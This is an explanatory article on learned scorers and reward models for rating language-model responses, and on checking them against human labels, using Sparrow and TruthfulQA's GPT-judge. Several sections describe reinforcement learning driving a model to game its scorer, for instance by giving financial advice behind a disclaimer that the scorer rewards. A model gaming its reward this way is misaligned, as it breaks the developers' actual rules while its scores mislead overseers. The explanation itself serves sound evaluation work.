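# Scoring language model responses with a learned evaluation model, and checking the scores against human labels

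## What a learned scorer does

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that scores how well a language model's response meets one stated objective, such as following a particular rule or telling the truth. Developers report these scores, for example by announcing that their assistant followed a rule in 97 percent of test conversations, and also use them to train the language model to write more responses that score well. Both uses assume that the scores accurately measure how well responses meet the objective, so developers compare them with labels people gave the same responses.

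### Language models, fine-tuning and the shortage of human labels

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To generate text, it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A response is the text the model generates after a prompt, which is usually a user's question and any earlier conversation. Because the draw is partly random, the same prompt can lead to many different responses, and some may follow a rule that others break.

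Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then went on to state governors and calendar trivia. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

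In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the exact tokens in those examples more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses of its own, without examples to copy. Each response gets a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less so. Researchers call the model under training the policy, a convenient name for any language model whose responses a scorer rates, even if no training follows.

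People could supply the rewards themselves if there were fewer responses. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run on a fairly small model, using eight processors, that generated eight responses to each of 128 prompts at every training step. The researchers kept the model from step 460, after the run had produced 471,040 responses. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer to a maths problem, so nobody had to read the responses. Most rules about how an assistant should behave have no such check. At a minute per response, one person would need about 7,850 hours to score that many, close to four years of full-time work, and each training step would have to wait for the previous step's scores.

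Cost is also a reason to use a learned scorer. Lambert estimates that a single preference judgement costs a dollar or more from a person, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and less than a cent from an AI model. That one small run would therefore cost at least $470,000 with people and under $5,000 with a model. Deployment produces even more responses to score, since OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). So people label a sample, and a scorer predicts how they would judge the rest.

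### A rule about financial advice

The example throughout is a rule that an assistant must not offer financial advice but may answer general questions about investment. It comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). The sample responses below are invented, as are all the numbers attached to this example here and in later sections.

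Suppose a user has $20,000 in savings and a car loan at 7 percent, and asks what to do with the money. The response "Pay off the loan today and put the rest in an S&P 500 index fund" is a clear violation, because it tells a particular person what to do with their money. If another user asks what an index fund is, the response "An index fund holds the shares in a market index, so its value rises and falls with that market" clearly complies, because the rule explicitly allows general questions.

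Suppose the user with the car loan instead gets the response, "I can't give financial advice, but most people with a loan at 7 percent pay it off before they invest." Its wording is a disclaimer and a general statement about what people do, but it effectively answers the user's question. Two careful readers could label it differently, and each could cite the rule to justify their label.

A real case of this kind came up with Sparrow, under a similar rule about medical advice. A user described a red, watering eye and asked whether it could be an infection. Sparrow replied that according to the internet it could be, added that it was not a doctor, and recommended seeing one. The human participant rated the conversation "probably break", but Glaese and colleagues describe it in their caption as Sparrow avoiding a medical diagnosis.

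### Intention, objective, label and score

A claim that an assistant "follows the financial-advice rule" could be about any of four things. The first is the developers' intent, perhaps that no user should lose money by acting on an unqualified machine's advice. The second is the written objective, here the text of the rule. The third is the human labels, the verdicts people reached when they applied that text to actual responses. The fourth is the scorer's output, a number such as 0.93.

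Social scientists have dealt with a similar chain for decades. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a political science framework that runs from a "background concept" (everything people might mean by a term) to a "systematized concept" (an explicit definition), then to measurement instruments, and finally to the measurements. The framework fits learned scorers closely, but Wallach and colleagues count both annotation guidelines and classifiers as instruments. For a learned scorer, it helps to keep the labels separate from the model's output, because developers check the output against the labels. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) attributes validity problems to mismatches between one level and the next, as the financial-advice rule illustrates.

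Developers can introduce an error when they write their intention down as a rule. For example, a rule against financial advice forbids the assistant from telling a user not to wire their savings to a stranger who promises to double them, though no developer would want it to withhold that warning. Human labels will not reveal the error if raters correctly apply the rule as written.

People can also apply a good rule badly because they are tired or lack the knowledge a case requires, or because the rule's wording doesn't settle the case. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and that some of the requirements were ambiguous. In the car-loan example, a hurried rater might see the opening disclaimer and mark the response compliant without considering the rest.

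Finally, the scorer can be wrong even when the labels it was trained on are right. If most of the training responses containing "I can't give financial advice" were compliant, the scorer may learn to give the phrase itself a high score. It will then pass a response that opens with this disclaimer and goes on to recommend a specific share.

Comparing scores with human labels is a good way to find where the scorer departs from the labels. It is much less effective at finding errors already in the labels, since a scorer that reproduces mistaken labels perfectly will show perfect agreement. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the score or the label is wrong. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, faced this problem when they built a test of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's published guidelines. They wrote a short rubric for each test prompt, stating what counts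 as compliance, and compared a grading model's verdicts under the rubric with human labels. Where the two differed, reviewers checked whether the fault lay in the rubric, the grading model's interpretation of it, or the human label. This procedure catches many errors, but it misses cases where the verdict and the label agree and are both wrong.

### The forms a scorer takes

Sparrow's rule scorer is a classifier that takes a dialogue and a rule and returns the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the rule was broken anywhere in the dialogue. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a compliance score. To turn the score into a verdict, developers choose a threshold, the score at which a response stops counting as a violation. Suppose the financial-advice scorer gives compliance scores of 0.03 to the instruction to pay off the loan, 0.98 to the definition of an index fund, and 0.55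 to the hedged answer about what most people do. Any sensible threshold separates the first two, but the hedged answer passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.6. If a policy produces many such responses, the choice of threshold can change the reported compliance rate a lot.

"Reward model" is the general name for a scorer whose output serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The most common kind returns a number with no upper or lower limit. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in each of which a person has picked the better one, and they fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If the scores of responses A and B are r_A and r_B, then

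P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If response A scores 2.0 and the other response scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 82 percent. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82 percent because the difference is still 1.5. As Lambert points out, only differences matter, so a score of 2.0 on its own does not show whether a response complies with any requirement. Finding a threshold on such a scale requires human labels.

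A developer can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model to grade. The prompt contains the rule, the conversation, often a rubric, and instructions for formatting the answer. Guo and Wolfe did this with GPT-5 Thinking, which returned a score from 1 to 7 with a written rationale. They counted only 6 and 7 as compliant.

These forms overlap. Researchers call a scorer a generative reward model when it gives its judgment as text, and *RightDiff* (2026) describes a growing family of these models that write a critique or rationale first. Such a scorer can still produce a number. In the version that *GRAM* (2025) describes, a language model predicts a label token, and the reward derived from it lies between 0 and 1. Sparrow's classifier is also a language model, fine-tuned to answer Yes or No.

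### Scoring one response and comparing two

A scorer can rate a response by itself or judge which of two is better. Calculating a compliance rate requires a separate verdict on each response, because the better of two responses can still break the rule. For example, nearly everyone would say the hedged answer is more compliant than the instruction to pay off the loan, but the hedged answer might still break the rule.

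People usually find it easier to choose between two responses than to put a number on one, and *IRPM* (2026) notes that numerical ratings of single responses cost more to collect at scale than preferences between pairs. This matters less when the label is a plain yes or no, as it is for a rule. *RewardAnything* (2025) objects that scoring responses singly ignores the relative differences between them, but also points out that the work of comparing grows with the square of the number of responses. Eight responses to a prompt need eight separate scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model is a compromise that learns from pairs and then scores responses one at a time.

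A model that is better at comparing responses does not always produce better scores. *RRC* (2026) trained a conventional reward model and a generative one from the same small language model, on the same preference data. The generative model was significantly better at ranking responses, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two models supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. *RRC* explains that generative models learn to express a preference between responses, while the training algorithm needs a number whose size is meaningful. Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail conventional ones on standard tests. This is compatible with *RRC*'s ranking result, because *RRC* held the base model and the data fixed and a comparison across published models does not.

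### Measuring a policy and training it

To measure a policy, developers hold it fixed, collect its responses to a set of test prompts, score them and calculate the share above the threshold. How much the scorer's mistakes distort this share depends on how often this particular policy writes responses that the scorer gets wrong. Suppose the financial-advice scorer wrongly passes every response that opens with a disclaimer and then gives advice, and 1 in 100 of the policy's responses does this. The reported compliance rate is then one percentage point too high. This error is limited, and a modest number of human labels would give a fair idea of its size.

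Training on the same scorer removes the bound. With 1,024 responses per step, as in the maths run above, about ten in the first step will be advice behind a disclaimer. Each gets a high reward where undisguised advice gets a low one, so the update makes the pattern more probable. The next step has more such responses, which are rewarded again. As the average score rises, a pattern that caused an error of one percentage point in measurement can become the policy's usual way of answering.

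Even small errors in the scorer can steer training. If eight responses to one prompt all break the rule equally badly, a perfect scorer would give them equal scores, but a real scorer gives them slightly different ones, and those differences are entirely error. Training then reinforces the response with the largest error in its favour. Over hundreds of thousands of responses, this amounts to a search for whatever the scorer rates too highly.

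Lambert treats the reward model as a proxy, at best correlated with the quality that developers care about, and reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser of whatever reward it is given. When the proxy and that quality diverge, the result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the intended objective has stopped improving or begun to fall. Good agreement with human labels before training is only limited protection, because those labels cover responses from the old policy. Training moves the policy towards responses that nobody has labelled, and fastest towards the ones that the scorer overrates.

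## Writing the objective and collecting human labels

### Writing the rule

Before collecting labels, developers have to decide whose judgement the labels should record. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it. The financial-advice rule needs prescriptive labels, because a compliance rate describes how often responses follow one company's rule. If the objective is that users find the assistant respectful, descriptive labels fit better, because the objective depends on users' own opinions.

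Raters who are told to apply a standard also need detailed guidelines for it. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Glaese and colleagues likewise found that raters agreed more when Sparrow's rules were specific.

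A bare ban on financial advice is closer to the short definition. A version that raters could apply might read:

> A response breaks the rule if it tells the user, directly or by implication, what to do with their own money. This applies even if the response includes a disclaimer or attributes the recommendation to "most people". The response may explain financial terms, refer the user to a qualified adviser, or warn against fraud. Judge only the assistant's last response, using the earlier conversation as context.

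This makes the hedged answer about the car loan a violation and allows the warning about the stranger who promises to double the user's savings. Some cases are still unclear, such as a plain "yes" to a user who asks whether people usually repay loans before investing. The guidelines should include several such examples, each with a verdict and a reason.

Some rules are too vague to apply consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models by having five other language models judge whether real chatbot responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of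 conversations. It is unclear, for example, whether a lasagne recipe breaks that rule because it indicates no such desire.

He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five of the vaguest rules. They scored disagreement among twelve readings of each rule from 0 (all give the same verdict) to 1 (an even split). Changing "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery to "must not promote or condone" them reduced average disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the original requires opposition and the revision doesn't, so the lasagne recipe now clearly passes. The rulemaker may have wanted that, but the fall in disagreement isn't evidence of it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

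In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model rewrote the rubric clauses on which a panel of model judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Whoever wrote the rubric therefore has to read each revision and check it against cases whose right answer they already know.

### Criteria drift

Even people who write an objective carefully find out what they want partly by reading responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria, writes several candidate checks for each one, and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The responses came from a model asked to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. Participants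 had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

The participants needed criteria to grade the responses, but grading changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad response they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept responses in which most of the items were proper nouns. Several went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable response to stay consistent with previous grades. When asked at the end whether the selected checks matched their grades, participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

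A study of nine people in one short session can show that criteria drift, but not how common the drift is or when it stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depended on the responses people saw. If so, a new policy that writes new kinds of responses can make people reconsider a rule that seemed settled.

Some drift in raters' criteria is an improvement, as when a rater notices a missing exception. Relaxing a criterion because the model often fails it is more worrying, since the standard then moves towards what the model already does. A pilot round helps with both. Raters label a few dozen responses, the developers revise the rule, and everyone starts again under a numbered version. If the rule changes later, raters need to relabel the old responses, because otherwise a rise in the compliance rate could come from the new rule rather than from a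 change in the model.

### Choosing the responses to label

If 1 in 100 of the assistant's responses breaks the rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten violations, which is very few to train on. The sample is also a poor test set, because a scorer that catches 90 percent of violations would catch only about two more than one that catches 70 percent.

When positive cases are rare, raters also miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested remedies on a medical crowdsourcing platform where people looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. The researchers kept blasts at 20 percent of the unlabelled items but varied their share of the items on which raters received feedback. Raters missed fewer blasts when the feedback items were balanced,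 and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. A team labelling financial advice could balance its feedback in the same way by mixing known violations into the queue and telling raters afterwards whether they were right.

To collect more violations, developers can run a draft scorer over a large pool of responses and label a larger share of those it flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for an online platform. A model's risk score raises an item's chance of selection but is never used as its label. Each labelled item is then weighted by 1 divided by its probability of selection to restore the original proportions.

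For example, suppose a draft scorer flags 2,000 of 100,000 responses. Raters label 500 of the flagged responses and find 200 violations, then label 500 of the other 98,000 and find one. The raw violation rate is 201 in 1,000, or 20.1 percent. But each labelled response from the flagged group stands for 4 responses and each one from the rest stands for 196, so the estimated number of violations in the pool is

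200 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 996,

or about 1 percent. The single violation outside the flagged group supplies almost a fifth of that estimate. If its rater had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.8 percent. Unflagged responses therefore need especially careful labelling, and leaving them out would hide every violation that the draft scorer doesn't recognise.

Weighting a sample to match the population can change the results substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents and deliberately over-sampled packages that contained scripts, which made up 40 percent of the sample but 11.5 percent of the population. Weighting for this and other imbalances lowered the estimated share of packages with flaws from 38.7 to 27.3 percent.

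If a policy breaks the rule so rarely that even a large pool contains few violations, developers can write prompts to provoke them, such as a message from a frightened user begging for a straight answer on whether to sell their shares. The responses are useful for training a scorer and for testing whether it catches violations. But developers don't know how likely such conversations are in ordinary use, so they can't weight the responses to reflect their true proportion and have to exclude them from any compliance rate for ordinary users.

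### Choosing the raters and the form of the label

A financial adviser will notice a recommendation in technical language that most people would miss. But advisers are expensive, and may apply the legal definition of advice out of habit when the company's rule is broader. Crowd workers are cheaper and closer to the assistant's users, but without training they tend to rely on their own views, as the raters with the short hate-speech definition did. Röttger and colleagues report a shift towards raters with relevant experience for this reason. For descriptive labels, the number of raters and how well they represent the population matter more than expertise. One toxicity study they cite used 641 raters for 15 items.

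A yes/no label suits a rule because it is quick to assign and gives a compliance rate directly, but it doesn't distinguish a confident "yes" from a guess. A scale records degrees, which suits an objective like clarity. However, one rater's 3 can be another's 4 unless the guidelines describe each point, and developers still have to choose a passing score. Pairwise labels are suited to training a reward model but can't supply a compliance rate.

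### When more than one label is defensible

Suppose 100 raters are asked whether the hedged answer about the car loan breaks the original, unexpanded rule. They must choose yes or no, and they split evenly. Perhaps 50 are sure it does and 50 are sure it doesn't, or perhaps all 100 think both labels are defensible and pick one at random. The labels are the same either way, but a developer who wants to block anything that could reasonably count as advice would have support from half the raters in the first case and all of them in the second.

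In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a single rater can consider more than one label correct. They compare forced-choice labels with response sets, in which raters mark every label they find reasonable. They prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions specify which option to pick when several seem right.

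When more than one label is reasonable, a model may choose differently from people, which matters when testing a scorer. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well it made filtering decisions and estimated how common a property was. Judges picked by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31 percent worse than those picked using response sets, which include every label a rater considers reasonable. In an earlier version with eight judges, the model that best matched people's filtering decisions on toxicity ranked second to last on forced-choice agreement.

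Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They varied the assumed chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until that chance reached 20 to 30 percent. The experiments therefore show how badly validation can go wrong when raters are ambivalent, but they don't measure how ambivalent real raters are.

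The remedies take little effort, so the problem is worth addressing despite this uncertainty. Developers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If they already have forced-choice labels, they can collect ratings both with and without the "maybe" option for a small subset. In the simulations, 100 of these paired ratings gave results almost as good as complete response sets.

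### Resolving disagreements

Several people should label each response without seeing one another's verdicts or the scorer's. If each of three raters is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three misread the same clause, the vote will be unanimous and still wrong.

A majority vote among raters is quick and removes most careless errors. In adjudication, an expert or the rule's author reads each disputed response, decides on a label and explains why. This takes longer and relies heavily on one person's interpretation, but it produces new examples for the guidelines. A third option is to record how the raters split, such as two of three seeing a violation. The evaluation model can learn from those proportions, but calculating a compliance rate still requires a cut-off for what counts as a violation.

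The right choice depends on why the raters disagreed. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes in the task, vague rules and differences in values. They studied 350 conversations between chatbots and users who were trying to provoke them, each labelled by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a small, readable model that predicted the rater's labels from features of the conversation, and compared it with a model fitted to experts' labels.

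Some raters had misunderstood the task or read carelessly. They marked safe responses as unsafe because the user's own message was harmful, although the instructions were to judge only the response. Clearer instructions, rater training, and test items with known answers can fix this. Giving a rater the same item twice also helps, since someone who contradicts their own earlier label probably wasn't paying attention. Inattention can also be subtler. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded language model answers over three rounds relied on length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a general impression. Asking about one criterion at a time makes the criteria harder to merge.

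Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user. The experts called these responses safe, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. Retraining those raters would only teach them the experts' unwritten assumption. The remedy is to rewrite the clause and relabel the responses it affects. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the clause used for each label. If two raters cite the same clause for opposite verdicts, its wording is the first thing to check.

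Raters who all understand a rule can still disagree because their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues found that college-educated raters considered a response suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less considered it safe. They treat this as a difference in priorities between groups, but the policy may have been unclear about whether a home remedy counts as medical advice. They accept that differing priorities and unclear policy are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side.

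When raters disagree because their values differ, developers can openly choose a standard for raters to apply, or they can keep the full range of labels and report results by group. Using the majority vote also sets a standard, but one that nobody has to defend. In this dataset, most demographic groups had recognisable objections to responses that the overall majority labelled safe, and a scorer trained on the majority label would not learn those objections.

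### A study in which people barely agreed

Raters sometimes agree so little that it is unclear what a scorer should match. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted a model's advice to users' personal values, such as achievement or security, and checked whether the advice was still well reasoned. They prompted GPT-4o to score its logical quality from 1 to 5, and validated the scorer with 549 ratings of 299 responses from 52 people. The raters' rubric described each point on the scale and told them to ignore whether they agreed with the advice.

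The researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between the judge and a person. The average ratings were:

| Version of the model | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Prompt naming the user's relevant values | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| Fine-tuning plus that prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard the higher agreement and the matching order as support for the judge. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because each person's rating combines a shared judgement with individual noise. Comparing two people involves two sets of noise, but comparing a person with a consistent judge involves only one. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation here, a judge that captured the shared judgement perfectly would reach about √0.10, or 0.32, with a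 single person. The actual figure of 0.21 is some way below that. The agreement also doesn't establish that the shared judgement is about logic, because people and the judge might both be rewarding fluent writing.

The averages give modest support for using the judge to rank versions of the model, although with three versions a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time. They don't support using it to measure how much quality was lost, because between the first and last versions the human average fell by 0.22 and the judge's by 0.56. The one or two human ratings per response are also too noisy to validate the judge's score for any particular response. Under the same rough assumptions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 36 raters per response for an average with a reliability of 0.8. Even that many would help only if the disagreement between raters is noise. If people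 have different ideas of what good reasoning is, a larger panel would just measure that disagreement more precisely.

The same researchers got a better result for a different objective, measuring how strongly responses expressed particular values. The 3,060 ratings from 51 people had a correlation of 0.48 with a separate model's scores. Each objective therefore needs its own validation, even within one project.

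### Splitting the labelled responses

Finally, developers divide the labelled responses into a training set, a gold set for tuning and a gold set for testing. They fit the scorer on the training set and use the tuning set to make choices such as the threshold or the wording of a grading prompt. They don't use the test set until those choices are final. All responses to the same prompt should go into the same set. Otherwise the scorer may do well on the test partly because it was fitted or tuned on other responses to the same prompts, such as the car-loan question.

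He and colleagues followed a similar plan when they rewrote vague rules. For each rule, they drew 20 training and 20 development conversations from those that caused the most disagreement, then measured the result on 5,000 randomly chosen, held-out conversations. Difficult cases are useful while a rule or scorer is still changing, but the final test needs ordinary cases too, or at least known selection probabilities so that the results can be reweighted to the original proportions.

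Developers should use the most raters and the most careful adjudication for the test set, since every wrong label there either makes a correct score look like a mistake or hides a real one. They should keep the responses on which raters disagreed and mark them as disputed. These responses are often the hardest for the scorer too, so removing them makes it look better than it is. Developers should also store each label with the version of the rule the rater was using.

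## Training a scorer on human labels

Once people have labelled the training set, developers train an existing language model to predict the labels. For each of thousands of examples, they give the model a response and the objective, compare its output with the human label, and adjust its parameters to reduce the difference. The type of label and the formula used to measure the difference determine what the finished score means.

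### Learning from yes/no labels

Sparrow's rule scorer uses a typical input format. Glaese and colleagues put each conversation into a fixed template that ended by stating the rule in full and asking whether Sparrow had followed it. The model had to produce Yes or No as the next token. For the labels, raters used a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers merged the two points on each side and discarded every "unsure". This gives the model cleaner examples but removes borderline cases like the hedged answer about the car loan.

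The loss is a number that measures how far the scorer's output is from the label, and training lowers its average. For yes/no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the scorer gave to the label people chose, then

loss = −ln(p).

Suppose people labelled "Pay off the loan today" a violation. If the scorer gave a violation a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30, about ten times as much. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Raising the scorer's raw output, before its conversion to a probability, lowers the loss at a rate equal to 1 minus the probability, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The scorer therefore changes most when it confidently disagrees with a label, even if the label is wrong.

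Training with cross-entropy also means that, with enough data, the score approaches the share of raters who would call a response a violation. Suppose the training set contains many responses like the hedged answer, and raters called 60 percent of them violations. The average loss on these responses is lowest when the scorer gives them a violation probability of 0.6. The score doesn't measure how serious a violation is, so a mild nudge towards index funds and an order to put everything into one share can both get 0.95 if nearly all raters call them advice.

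The probabilities also depend on how common violations were in the training set. Of Sparrow's 1,013 ratings on financial advice, 16 percent were violations, because participants were trying to get the model to break the rule. If only 1 percent of ordinary responses break the rule, a scorer trained on that mix will give them probabilities that are too high. A response scored at 0.5 would have about a 5 percent chance of being a violation, assuming that violations and compliant responses each look the same in both settings. Developers can correct the probabilities or choose the threshold on a tuning set of ordinary conversations.

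### Learning from pairs

For pairwise labels, developers apply the same logarithm to the Bradley–Terry probability. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73 percent. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first and 1.31 if they prefer the second. Training moves the scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second.

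Developers can make a scorer output a single number instead of text by adding a small layer, called a head, that converts the model's internal representation of the last token into that number. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow's preference scorer this way, on comparisons of up to five responses. The probability of choosing a given response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each response's score.

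They also dealt with two weaknesses of comparisons. A scorer can't learn to penalise irrelevant responses by comparing two relevant ones, so they added a random response from another conversation to each comparison. A choice between two bad responses also doesn't show how bad they are, so raters could mark every option as bad. Training then treated the comparison as if it included an imaginary response with a score of 0, which pushed the scores of the bad responses below zero. This gives the scale a rough fixed point that ordinary pairwise labels don't provide, although that point reflects general quality, not compliance with any rule.

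### GPT-judge, a scorer for truthfulness

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) trained a scorer that researchers used for several years to measure truthfulness. Their benchmark has 817 questions, written to elicit false answers that many people believe, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful, so they rated informativeness separately.

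Lin and colleagues labelled the models' answers themselves, following a written procedure. They then fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which they named GPT-judge, to classify answers as true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers they had written, both true and false, and about 15,500 labelled answers from language models. The score was the probability that GPT-judge assigned to the token "yes".

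To see how GPT-judge would do on unfamiliar models, they set aside one of four model families at a time, trained on the other three, and tested on the missing one. They report accuracies of 90 to 96 percent. Accuracy was about 90 percent on UnifiedQA, whose architecture and style of answering differ from those of the GPT families, and 89.5 percent on answers from a person. The detailed results vary more:

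| Source of the answers | Share true, by human label | GPT-judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.8% | 93.5% | 73.3% |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 54.0% | 91.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, prompted for long answers | 35.7% | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| A person | 94% | 89.5% | 94% |

GPT-judge did worse on the person's answers than a rule that calls every answer true. The person got about 15 of 250 questions wrong, so the rule would make about 15 errors, while GPT-judge made about 26. At least 11 of GPT-judge's errors must therefore have been true answers that it marked false. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-judge had trouble with long, qualified or indirect answers, which were scarce in its training set. For example, it marked as false the person's statement that in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale the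 ugly duckling becomes a swan.

When a scorer is used to estimate a rate, such as the share of answers that are true, its errors in opposite directions partly cancel. GPT-judge labeled 20.6 percent of GPT-3 175B's answers true, close to the 20.4 percent that humans labeled true. For the long answers, it labeled 40.5 percent true and humans labeled 35.7 percent true, so most of its errors there were false answers labeled true.

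These tests used new models, but Lin and colleagues included all 817 questions in every training set because they wanted GPT-judge to score answers to those questions only. That is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but it means the accuracies don't apply to other questions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) distinguishes performance on future models' responses ("future-proofing") from performance on unseen questions ("question generalization"). *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) is more critical of fine-tuned judges in general, describing them as classifiers overfitted to a single task.

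### What replaced GPT-judge

By February 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 model behind GPT-judge, making GPT-judge unusable. AllenAI then built an open replacement, *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, on Llama 2. AllenAI warns in the documentation that the replacement may fail on new prompts.

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, tested this replacement on newer models. They labelled 400 English answers from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, fact-checking any claims that went beyond the reference answers. Cohen's kappa between the Llama 2 judge and the human labels was 0.71. They also trained Gemma 2 9B as a judge on Lin and colleagues' data and machine translations of it, and it reached 0.74. Agreement between two human labellers was similar. Labels from 2021 could therefore still train a useful scorer for models released three years later,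 at least on the same questions.

The new judge may still have been too lenient with some models. It rated 84 percent of Gemma 2 27B's English answers as truthful across the whole benchmark, while people rated 73 percent as truthful on a sample of 100 questions. A harder sample may not explain the gap, since the two figures for Llama 3 8B were almost equal, at 66 and 67 percent.

Judges for informativeness did much worse. Their agreement with people was very low on answers from models tuned to follow instructions, and many of the judges found no uninformative answers. The tuned models gave few such answers, which makes kappa unstable. On a base model, which had only the initial text-prediction training, kappa was 0.78.

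Instead of training a judge, *TruthFlow* (2025) prompted GPT-4 with the correct and incorrect reference answers. Scores from this method depend heavily on the choice of model. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) had three general models judge the same stored answers from Llama 3 8B. The share judged both true and informative ranged from 39.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 63.2 percent in one of two runs with Llama 3.3 70B. Sun collected no human labels, so could not determine which judge was closest to people's verdicts.

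*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) presents a version of TruthfulQA that needs no judge, because the model under test picks between one true and one false answer. But *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical model that tells the true answers from the false ones without seeing the question. Its six features include word count, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A scorer trained on similar reference answers could learn the same shortcuts.

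### Sparrow, one scorer for many rules

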